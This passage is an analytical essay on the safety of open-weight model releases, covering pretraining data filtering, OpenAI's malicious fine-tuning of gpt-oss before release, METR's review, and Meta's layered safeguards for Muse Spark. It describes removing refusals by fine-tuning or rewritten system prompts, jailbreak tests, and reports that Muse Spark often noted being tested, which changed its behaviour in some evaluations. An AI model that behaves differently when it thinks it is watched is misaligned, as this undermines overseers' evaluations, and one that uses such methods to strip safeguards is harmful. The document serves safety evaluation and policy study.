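Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a small classifier to score every pretraining document for CBRN danger, removed those above a threshold, and trained pairs of models, one with the filtered data and one with the unfiltered. At a medium model size, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. The team calls this a 33 per cent reduction because guessing gives 25 per cent, and the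 margin above guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. That is a fair way to count, but the drop is still only 2.9 points on a model that had little of this knowledge to begin with. General knowledge, prose and code did not suffer significantly. The team left to future work the question of whether fine-tuning could restore the removed knowledge.

In Anthropic's experiment, the small classifier alone lowered the CBRN scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model given a written definition of harm, did best of the team's classifiers on the test documents, but when the team added it as a second check after the small classifier, the combined filter slightly raised the scores. A language model wrote the test documents, and Chen and colleagues suspect that real pretraining text differs enough from them that a classifier chosen this way makes mistakes.

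| Model | What the developer took out | Effect on hazardous knowledge | Fine-tuning attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | CBRN documents, plus about half of several biology datasets | No visible gap against o4-mini, which had more biology data | Yes, but without restoring the filtered documents |
| Research models of 6.9 billion parameters | 8.42% of pretraining documents | Down to chance in the harder test format | 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens |
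| Anthropic's medium-sized model | Documents above a danger threshold | From 33.7% to 30.8%, with chance at 25% | None |

Outsiders can't compare these results more closely because companies disclose so little. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers mention filtering for harm, but none gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, called the companies "incredibly secretive" in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) and attributed this to competition and copyright concerns.

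### Why half is so different from none

Hazardous facts turn up in more than one place. Suppose one appears in ten documents and a developer drops each document with a probability of one half. The chance that all ten disappear is 1 in 1,024, and on average five copies remain in the training data. If a filter instead catches 95 per cent of such documents, the chance that all ten disappear is about 60 per cent, and on average 0.5 copies remain. Random halving completely removes only the rarest facts, and it removes harmless and dangerous biology at the same rate.

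Copies that slip through filtering can still teach a model a surprising amount. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from stray French phrases in English documents. If stray phrases can do that, half of a biology collection can teach most of what the whole collection would.

Their own experiments measured the difference. They trained models of between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For each model, they estimated how much less computing would have produced an unfiltered model equally bad at medicine. At the largest size, removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computing about thirtyfold. Removing individual tokens, which can cut a medical sentence and keep the rest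 of its document, was equivalent to a cut of more than 7,000-fold. By the same measure, halving the biology in a model's training data might weaken its biology about as much as a twofold to fourfold cut in computing. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the model also learns some biology from the rest of its data, so it isn't surprising that OpenAI found no gap.

A filter can do better than halving even with imperfect labels. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier works well if the developer sets it to remove too much instead of too little and spends enough on pretraining. This setting also removes harmless text, which a company selling a general assistant may be unwilling to accept.

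Filtering is also unsuited to some harms. Researchers who filtered toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on inclination. A laboratory procedure is precise and comes from few documents, so a model that has never read them can't reproduce it, while insulting people or agreeing to a bad request takes no special knowledge.

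### How much tampering a filter can take

The resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* seems less impressive when measured in dollars. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours, which would cost about $100 to $170 at an assumed rent of $3 to $5 per processor-hour. The team stopped at 10,000 steps, so the experiment shows only that breaking the filter would cost more than this. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not very many steps, since anyone equipped to run a hundred can run a few thousand more for very little.

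They put more hope in the scarcity of good training material. The team that made the WMDP tests and datasets spent over $200,000 on them, and truly dangerous material would be harder to put together. That would deter an amateur, but it is a weaker barrier to the attacker Wallace and colleagues considered, who can collect expert data and spend millions of dollars on computing. Once someone has assembled a dataset, others can also share it, and much of what a filter removes came from the public web. *Deep Ignorance* leaves open how the effort of building such a dataset relates to the damage it does, so the size of this barrier is unknown. *DETER* (2026) attempts to raise it by using the excluded documents as a defence, pretraining a model so that later fine-tuning on them works less well.

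All of this evidence comes from small models. gpt-oss-120b is about 17 times the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models and 65 times the size of the largest that Rathi and Radford trained. Their results favour filtering, which grew more effective with every increase in model size they tried. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats these results as the most relevant evidence on scale, but they stop at 1.8 billion parameters. Each fine-tuning step is also more expensive on a bigger model. But bigger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so an attacker may need fewer steps, and they are better at working out a missing piece from the chemistry and microbiology around it. Testing the effect of scale properly would require pretraining large models in pairs, one filtered and one unfiltered, which few organisations outside the big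 laboratories can afford.

The cost of undoing a filter also has an upper limit, since no attacker would pay more than it takes to train an equally capable model without one. At three dollars a processor-hour, the 2.1 million hours used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost a little over $6 million, and that figure falls as chips and training methods improve. An attacker who wants only the missing biology should need to spend far less.

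The durability of gpt-oss's data filtering may not matter, because filtering can resist tampering only if it kept something out of the model. The comparison with o4-mini gives no sign that halving the biology data did so. If the CBRN filter kept out something more important, OpenAI has not published a test that would show it.

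## gpt-oss: OpenAI's attempt to make the model dangerous before releasing it

OpenAI could not use its data filters to prove that gpt-oss lacked dangerous knowledge, and it knew that downloaders could train the refusals away. It therefore based its case for release on measuring how dangerous the model could become if attackers retrained it. Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI object that a determined attacker would modify the model first. They applied malicious fine-tuning to gpt-oss-120b in biology and hacking, then compared the result with other models and, where they could, with human experts.

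OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also tracks how much a model could speed up AI research. The team left this out because gpt-oss was far below the framework's High level in this category. The model's ordinary training had already included many programming and research tasks, so a little more of this training was unlikely to add much.

### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect expert data in the dangerous field and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker also has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at a task. But the attacker cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

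The attacker's assumed budget is slightly at odds with their assumed inability to train such a model themselves, because training gpt-oss-120b would cost roughly $6 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. An attacker at the top of the assumed range would lack know-how and money for failed runs more than money for the final run.

OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own researchers and the training system for its commercial reasoning models, so the simulated attacker was probably better equipped than most real ones. The High threshold in biology concerns novices, who could not do this training themselves but could download a version trained by a skilled team. That team might not intend harm, since Wallace and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model for ordinary science or security work could raise its dangerous abilities as a side effect.

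### The biology run

The team began with the extra training that removed the model's refusals. Without it, some tests would have measured only whether the model was willing to answer. On long questions about creating biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it declined to answer. Rival models also refused, so the team used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get answers from them.

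OpenAI then continued the reinforcement learning on a set of expert biology tasks, giving the model a web browser. In the company's earlier work, browsing had considerably raised models' scores on biological risk tests. OpenAI also made extra training material on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill where gpt-oss had been furthest behind human experts in early trials.

The main comparisons were with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below High, and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests to approximate what someone could get out of o3 with jailbreaks.

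| Test | What it measures | Human experts | gpt-oss-120b after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Knowledge and planning across five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts and below o3; about level with the three open-weight models |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on matters that people mostly learn by doing the work | 63% for an expert who beats four in five colleagues; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two expert marks; one point above o3; about level with Kimi K2 |
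| ProtocolQA | Finding serious errors in published laboratory procedures | Median 42%; stricter expert mark 54% | Below both expert marks and below o3; slightly above R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in procedures from experts' own laboratories that are not online | 36.4% for an expert who beats four in five colleagues | Below the expert mark and below o3; clearly above the three open-weight models |

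The fine-tuned model was good at answering questions but worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) differs slightly from the paper and puts o3 ahead on tacit knowledge as well. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the card covers the released one, so a difference of about a point between their results means little.

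SecureBio, which had also examined ChatGPT Agent, ran four more tests covering virology, work with particular pathogens, basic molecular biology and rare specialist knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also gave the model longer design tasks and manually tried to elicit harmful help, and found it generally stronger than R1-0528 but less reliable and less thorough than o3. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include.

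The team used more computing power to answer each question, by having several copies of the model answer it and taking the most common answer, but the scores stayed about the same.

### The hacking run

To train the model in hacking, the team used capture-the-flag challenges, contest puzzles in which competitors exploit a deliberately flawed program to recover hidden text. The model trained on 264 challenges from school, university and uncategorised contests, using a terminal, common security tools and a web browser. The team kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. Contestants often post their solutions online, so the team had o3 list websites with solutions, then blocked them.

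This training achieved little. On the professional challenges, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but within the margin of error, and 3 points below o3. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, where an attacker has to chain several steps together. Wallace and colleagues expect that a security professional could solve all five, but every model scored 0 per cent without hints. The paper implies that hints produced some successes, but the model card reports that no model solved any network even with them.

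Removing refusals and adding a browser accounted for most of the gains in biology, but neither helped with hacking. gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks. Even after training, it did not try to browse in 74 per cent of its attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4 per cent. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. The team also trained it on successful attempts by a precursor of o3, and had it choose the best of several possible next steps, but no such method gained more than four points.

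An attacker can also simply keep trying. To estimate how far this would go, the team fitted a curve to the model's success rate over repeated attempts:

success rate after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

p is the chance of success in one attempt, and α describes how much a retry differs from the attempts before it. Each retry is independent of earlier attempts when α is 1, but retries tend to fail for the same reasons when α is lower. For example, with p at 20 per cent and 16 attempts, the formula gives 97 per cent when α is 1 and 59 per cent when α is 0.5.

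On this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to reach a success rate of 75 per cent. OpenAI's usual score allows 12 attempts, so the estimate is a long extrapolation and the true number could be quite different. Wallace and colleagues think a well-funded attacker could manage 367 attempts when searching open-source code for flaws on private machines, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

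### How the results became a release decision

Wallace and colleagues did not claim to settle whether gpt-oss was safe to release. That decision also depended on threat models and available safeguards. As part of it, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's own training system. The framework therefore did not require the safeguards for a High model, which OpenAI could not have enforced once people had downloaded the weights.

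The group's conclusion concerns absolute risk, so it would hold even if no other open-weight model existed. The group reached it because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most tests, and a real attacker was unlikely to fine-tune gpt-oss better than OpenAI had.

o3 was close to the line, however. According to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, o3 had already beaten the expert marks on three of four biology tests, leaving only ProtocolQA. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI did treat as High, was only slightly better than its predecessors. OpenAI could consistently put the two models on different sides of the threshold, because ChatGPT Agent did better than o3 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss mostly did worse. But the distance between them was small for a decision that OpenAI could not reverse.

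The argument about marginal risk has a different weakness, because its result changed while OpenAI was working on it. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored higher. TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model* reported that Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 on 11 July 2025 and that OpenAI postponed its own open model indefinitely the next day, with chief executive Sam Altman citing the need for more safety tests. Qwen 3 Thinking also came out during the review. OpenAI added both rivals to its comparison and found that, on most biology tests, at least one of them came near the fine-tuned gpt-oss. This strengthened the case for release, although gpt-oss was no less capable than before. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it waited for this reason, but a developer that did wait could make the marginal risk argument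 more easily.

Models with equal scores can also differ in who can use them. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, which would take up about 500 gigabytes even at half a byte each. Holding them would require at least seven 80-gigabyte processors, while gpt-oss-120b can run on one. Someone who wants Kimi K2's biological knowledge but can afford only one processor gains something from gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues conclude in the abstract of the paper's later conference version that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. This conclusion goes beyond what they tested, since most of the tests measured skill at harmless stand-ins for an attacker's tasks. How much harm a given skill leads to depends on who uses the model and what else they need, such as materials and laboratory experience.

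### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI had METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang criticise its method. The reviewers read an early draft of the paper and details of the training data, saw results from o4-mini, which OpenAI had already put through malicious fine-tuning, and spent an hour questioning the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as urgent.

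METR made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counts nine of those as adopted, while METR's table lists eight as implemented. METR considers another partially addressed, which probably explains the difference.

OpenAI improved the study in response to the review. METR had asked for checks on ProtocolQA, an earlier version of which had overestimated performance. OpenAI corrected the test and reran every model. It also added the training material on faulty procedures and created TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures no model could have found online.

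OpenAI rejected a proposal to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria. A reviewer had argued that the test covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly, and OpenAI replied that it measures something the other tests miss. Without ProtocolQA, the brand-new TroubleshootingBench would have been the only biology test in METR's account on which o3 still fell short of experts, and the claim that o3 was below High would have been much harder to defend.

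OpenAI largely did not meet METR's most important request, which was for clear criteria for High, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. Pre-registering a threshold means fixing it before seeing the results, which stops a company from changing it to suit a model it wants to release. But OpenAI did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore see that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored below o3, but they have to take OpenAI's word that o3 was below High.

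METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only suggestions that related to catastrophic risk, that it could carry out within 14 working days, and that would either bring out more of the model's dangerous abilities or add tests. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The review did not cover an attacker with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and publishes the result.

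METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. METR states that the approval process did not change its conclusions, but it removed one passage at OpenAI's request, which compared the published paper with the confidential draft. The passage was part of METR's discussion of how OpenAI responded to the request for clear criteria, the most contested point of the review.

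### Weak points in the test

A test like this understates the danger if the testers bring out less of the model's ability than a real attacker would. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was small and patchy. For example, it included many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their model worked alone with a browser or a terminal, although other researchers have had better results from systems in which one agent plans and assigns tasks to others. They also did not add back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. Tse and colleagues want worst-case tests to cover much more than fine-tuning, including direct edits to the weights and merging with other models.

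OpenAI replies that it used its best methods and that the extra ones it tried added little. For hacking this is fairly convincing, because the model made general mistakes that a little specialist training was unlikely to fix. The biology result is less certain, since better expert data might have made the model more capable. Getting close to OpenAI's result also doesn't require a millionaire's budget, because most of the gain came from removing refusals, which is cheap, and from browsing, which gpt-oss can do as released.

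OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be dangerous but left the rival models unaltered, and it ran the rivals without browsing in its internal biology tests. Both choices bias the comparison against gpt-oss. If an unaltered Kimi K2 roughly matches the fine-tuned gpt-oss, a fine-tuned Kimi K2 would probably do better still. The study therefore overstates how much danger gpt-oss added to what was already available, so the release's marginal risk looks lower than the study suggests. The same fact is worrying for absolute risk, because the study did not measure how dangerous the rivals could become, and at least one of them may have been nearer to the High threshold than gpt-oss was.

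*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* describes attacks that need no fine-tuning and instead rely on manipulated prompts or changes to a model's internal signals while it runs. The attacks substantially raised the rate of harmful answers from three small open-weight models, including models whose safeguards were meant to withstand harmful fine-tuning. They are a problem for a developer that relies on refusals, but less of one for OpenAI's argument, because OpenAI assumed the refusals would fail and measured the model without them. An easier way around the refusals would let more people use the model's existing abilities without making the model more capable. That matters much more for a model that is High without its refusals than for one that stays below High.

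The hardest objection to answer is that OpenAI tested the model once, in the summer of 2025, but released it permanently. Its estimate of how dangerous the model could be made is an upper limit only for the methods available then.

Attackers may lose interest in gpt-oss as more capable open-weight models appear. In 2026, British and American government testers ran newer open-weight models through a simulated attack on a company network. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. These scores can't be compared with gpt-oss's 0 per cent because OpenAI used a different test. Still, somebody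 looking for a hacking model today would hardly start with gpt-oss. That makes it less dangerous that OpenAI cannot withdraw the model, but only because other developers have since released more capable ones. The same may be less true in biology, where nobody has published a similar measurement of how far newer open-weight models have surpassed gpt-oss.

### Who else has run the test

No outside group appears to have repeated malicious fine-tuning on gpt-oss. To avoid helping attackers, OpenAI kept the fine-tuned weights and some of the training data private and described the method only in outline, which makes the work difficult to repeat. Repeating it would also require a budget like the one OpenAI assumed. SecureBio tested versions that OpenAI had already fine-tuned, and METR based its recommendations on o4-mini.

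Public tests of tampering serve a different purpose. *TamperBench* provides a standard way to attack open-weight models and covers 21 models and nine kinds of tampering. It measures whether a model's safeguards survive and whether the model remains useful. A developer could use it to learn how easily its model's refusals can be removed, but not how close a determined expert could bring the model to High.

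Other developers have been slow to test their own releases with malicious fine-tuning. Thinking Machines did so for Inkling, but Meta did not for Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter programming model. Meta explains in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) that it assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It calls malicious fine-tuning a valuable direction and intends to explore it in future evaluations.

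Meta's assumption is true of most malicious users, but they can download a copy that an expert has altered, so it isn't a good reason to leave out the test. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy, argues that people can probably remove the guardrails from every open-weight model. It calls for developers to test how well their models resist this before release. Tse and colleagues go further and regard worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary.

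### A series of small steps

Open-weight models can still reach High through a series of releases that each add little, and two features of the study by Wallace and colleagues make this gradual rise easy to miss.

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models may understate its relative strength for two reasons. First, some of the tests have margins of error several points wide, so a model three points stronger than its predecessor can appear equal to it. Second, OpenAI asked whether any open-weight model came near gpt-oss on each test, and the closest rival could differ from test to test, because none led on all of them. A new model that only equals the best rival on every test is stronger overall than any of those rivals. An attacker could switch between models for different tasks, which reduces the difference, but a single model that does everything is easier to use.

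gpt-oss soon became part of the baseline for judging another open-weight model, Meta's Code World Model. Meta compared it with gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick, all of which anyone could already download. On Cybench, a public collection of 40 hacking challenges, Code World Model solved 10, compared with 11 for gpt-oss-120b, 10 for Qwen3-Coder and 7 for Llama 4 Maverick. Code World Model also scored at or below the others on most biology and chemistry tests. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risks and published the weights.

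Meta compared Code World Model with gpt-oss as OpenAI had released it. Gpt-oss sometimes gave general advice instead of attempting an attack, and Meta suspects that this contributed to the model's failure on the hardest Cybench challenges. This did not help Meta's case, because a weaker gpt-oss makes Code World Model look more dangerous by comparison. But Meta's case did benefit from testing Code World Model without fine-tuning, since nobody knows how much more dangerous an expert could make it. OpenAI had run a worst-case test of gpt-oss, but Meta's comparison included only the ordinary version's scores.

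OpenAI guards against drift with an absolute test, which a model fails if fine-tuning raises it to High, however little the model adds to what is already public. This works only for developers that apply the test and abide by the result. As long as OpenAI keeps its threshold private, other companies cannot adopt the same one, and outsiders cannot check whether it has changed between releases.

The test also leads to fewer releases as models improve. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. A developer that ran the same test on such a model would have to keep it on its own servers or find a safeguard that still works after users download the model. Wallace and colleagues suggest more research on ways to stop users from training a model for particular tasks, and more spending on society's defences against biological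 and cyber attacks.

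## Meta: Muse Spark withheld, then a version released

Meta published the weights of its main language models for three years, beginning with Llama in February 2023. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), this gave Meta influence over the industry, while rivals earned more by selling access to models whose weights they kept private.

On 8 April 2026 Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, but did not release the weights. People could use it through the Meta AI app and website, and a few developers got a private preview of the API. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* suggested that Meta withheld the weights because it had spent so much on computing and staff that its models had to start earning money. Muse Spark was also far stronger than its predecessors. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, gave it 52 points on its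 index of general ability, while Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 a year earlier. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company had "plans to open-source future versions".

Meta's safety testing gave the company another reason to withhold the weights. Without safeguards, Muse Spark reached the level of chemical and biological risk at which Meta's rules require safeguards, and two of the four kinds Meta used exist only on its servers.

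### One framework for both kinds of release

Those rules are in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta published a revised version with Muse Spark. The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably test or monitor AI systems. Meta gives a model one of three ratings in each area: critical, high, or moderate or lower. A model is high risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, a specific route to a catastrophe. In one such scenario, a small group with little skill learns to carry out complex biological work.

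Meta usually rates a model first without its safety measures, then adds safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. A high-risk model can go ahead once Meta has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the remaining risk. In April, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk were responsible for the decision.

The framework uses the same ratings for hosted and downloadable models. Meta promises a safety report for each "closed or open" release. It also promises to update a report promptly when a change in circumstances, such as "transitioning from a closed deployment to an open release", materially alters its earlier assessment. Meta therefore accepts that a rating it gave a hosted model may not hold once people can download it.

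The residual rating depends on which safeguards are in place, so the rating for an open release should count only safeguards that a downloader can't remove. Meta also says that its testing considers how it will release a model and how users might enhance the model's abilities. When the weights are published, the most obvious way to enhance them is fine-tuning.

### The rating before safeguards

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rates the model high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards. Like OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent, Meta chose the rating because it could not rule out that level of risk, although its tests had not shown that anyone could build a weapon with the model's help.

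Meta first tested Muse Spark's ordinary scientific skills. On SecureBio's virology test, the model scored 49.7 per cent, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and well above human experts. On WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test that O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models, it scored 88.4 per cent. Experts had scored about 60 per cent on a subset of the questions. Vaccine researchers need the same skills, so high scores are weak evidence of how much the model would help an attacker.

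Meta therefore worked with Faculty, a British AI company, on 44 tasks modelled on the steps most likely to stop a real attacker. Some were scientific, such as making or purifying an agent, and others involved planning and secrecy. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the marks and "likely enabling" if it earned at least 70 per cent. It gave the same tasks to three unnamed open-weight models.

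| Tasks on which the model was at least "possibly enabling" | Muse Spark, with most safety training left out | Strongest open-weight model | Second open-weight model | Third open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 4 of 14 |
| Planning and operations | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

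The scores could be too low, because the models had no internet access or other tools. They could also be too high, because Meta ignored the critical failures listed in the marking schemes. These were mistakes serious enough to ruin an attempt, but Meta's experts could not agree on what counted as one. An answer containing such a mistake could therefore still pass as enabling. The strongest open-weight model also marked every answer, including its own. A separate group of specialists read some of Muse Spark's answers for Meta and agreed that, without safeguards, the model could lower the barriers for an attacker.

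Muse Spark passed 30 of the 44 tasks and the strongest open-weight model passed 29. Anyone who wanted this kind of help in April could already download a model about as good. Meta rated Muse Spark on absolute risk, though it could have used that result to argue that publishing the model would pose little marginal risk.

Meta also had to use a jailbreak, because the open-weight models and even the version of Muse Spark without most of its safety training refused some of the tasks. Meta rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, to include a new safety policy permitting chemical and biological topics. This cut refusals to a manageable level with no apparent loss of quality, although the weakest open-weight model still refused many of the planning tasks. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can write its system prompt, which takes much less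 skill than fine-tuning.

Meta rated Muse Spark moderate or lower in the other two areas even without safeguards. The model solved 65.4 per cent of the hacking challenges in Cybench on the first attempt, compared with 93 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It solved 70 per cent of isolated hacking tasks but could not chain them together, and it completed none of ten attacks that required moving through several computers. On loss of control, Meta found the model's engineering and research skills too limited for the long, independent projects that would worry the company most.

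The hacking rating would be easier to apply to a downloadable version of the model than the biology rating. The hacking rating is based on what the model couldn't do, so removing the refusals would not change it much. The final biology rating, moderate or lower, depends on the safeguards.

### Four layers of safeguards

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) lists training data filtering, safety training, product guardrails and automated monitoring of live use.

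Meta has published little about the data filter. Its launch post partly credits the filter for Muse Spark's refusals, which is odd, because a filter mainly affects what a model knows, and a model can refuse a question whether or not it knows the answer. Muse Spark's score on WMDP-Bio suggests that the filter was mild or aimed at something narrower than the test covers. The model scored 88.4 per cent, close to GPT-5.4's 88.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90.1, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filters lowered their models' scores on this test. Like OpenAI with gpt-oss, Meta may have removed some dangerous documents without leaving a gap that a general test can detect.

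In safety training, Meta taught Muse Spark both its rules and the reasons behind them, hoping the model would handle unfamiliar requests better. The results for the model on its own were mixed. Automated attacks got it to help with hacking 9.0 per cent of the time, compared with 31.7 to 59.0 per cent for rival models. But when an attacking program could adapt over several turns of conversation, Muse Spark broke Meta's general content rules 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with 37.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 31.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

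Muse Spark may also have behaved better in some tests than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that the model mentioned being tested more often than any other the group had examined. Meta found such mentions in 19.8 per cent of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0 per cent from internal ones. They affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities.

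Product guardrails are the checks and instructions that Meta puts around the model in the Meta AI app. Meta reports refusal rates for chemical and biological requests only for the model with these guardrails in place. This system refused 98.0 per cent of the 501 prompts in BioTIER, SecureBio's test of dangerous biology requests, and 99.4 per cent of requests about chemical weapons. It still refused more than 92 per cent of the BioTIER prompts under each of five standard jailbreaks. These jailbreaks used fixed templates, which are easier to defend against than an attacker who learns from each refusal. Meta says it plans to investigate attacks that adapt.

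Meta AI refused more biology requests than its rivals, but the comparison favours Meta. Meta tested its complete product against models accessed through cloud providers' APIs, without the protections in the rivals' apps. The tests therefore can't show whether Muse Spark's training is better, or how often the model would refuse without the app.

On hacking misuse, Meta reports that the guardrails reduced the share of successful attacks from 9.0 to 8.2 per cent, so the model's training accounted for most of the resistance to attacks on that test. The guardrails also made the system refuse more harmless security questions. Muse Spark alone refused 11.0 per cent of them, while Meta AI refused 17.6 per cent in its slower "Thinking" mode and 30.3 per cent in its "Instant" mode. Meta may consider that acceptable in a general chat app, but a company building a security product probably would not.

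Meta describes monitoring systems that deter persistent misuse and examine users' activity over long periods, and classifiers that look for hacking misuse after it happens. It gives no detection rates and says disclosing the full set of safeguards would weaken them. Outsiders can't tell how much of the lower rating depends on this monitoring.

| Layer | What Meta measured | What a downloader would get |
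|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | No separate result for chemistry and biology; 88.4% on WMDP-Bio, close to rivals | The same weights, with no visible gap in general biology knowledge |
| Safety training | 9.0% of hacking-misuse attacks succeeded, as did 44.6% of adaptive attacks on the general content rules | The trained refusals, until someone trains or prompts them away |
| Product guardrails | The complete system refused 98.0% of dangerous biology requests and 99.4% of chemical weapons requests | Nothing |
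| Monitoring and deterrence | No published detection rates | Nothing |

### A rating for a chat app

Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of the April assessment because it assumed "a user without access to model weights". That was a sensible assumption for a hosted model, but it means the rating of moderate or lower applies to Muse Spark inside Meta AI, not to a downloadable copy.

The rating before safeguards is a better guide to the risk of releasing the weights, but it probably understates what a capable attacker could do with them. Unlike OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss, Meta's test version of Muse Spark had no browser in the 44 attack tasks and got no extra biology training.

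Meta also postponed a full assessment of new kinds of biological weapon until a future release called for one, and concentrated on known weapons, which it considered most relevant to a chat app. It thought Muse Spark might show similar risks with new weapons. The people attempting such weapons would be well-resourced experts, who would benefit most from connecting the model to biological design software. Meta tested Muse Spark's ability to use such software on five computational biology tasks, where it averaged 46.2 out of 100, compared with 58.5 for GPT-5.4 and 59.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer supporting software could raise the scores, as Meta noted, and someone with the weights can connect any tools they like.

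Meta relied on the same safeguards when it added Contemplating, a mode in which several copies of Muse Spark work on a problem together. In its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta again could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards and again rated the protected chat service moderate or lower. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, outside developers could also use the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, through an API and connect it to tools. Meta still ran the model, so it could still check requests and cut off customers.

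### Zuckerberg's case for release, and Muse Glimmer

On 10 August 2026 Meta returned to open weights by releasing Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta also promised to release the weights of the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Meta had begun hosting that model only days earlier.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay the same day, *The Future is for Everyone*, in which he argues that safety comes from a balance of power. He finds it "inherently problematic" to claim that AI is so dangerous that a few institutions must control it, and says that hoping for a benevolent absolute power has not worked in the past. He also wants American open models to lead the world, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*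 (2026), while Chinese developers were releasing advanced and cheaper ones.

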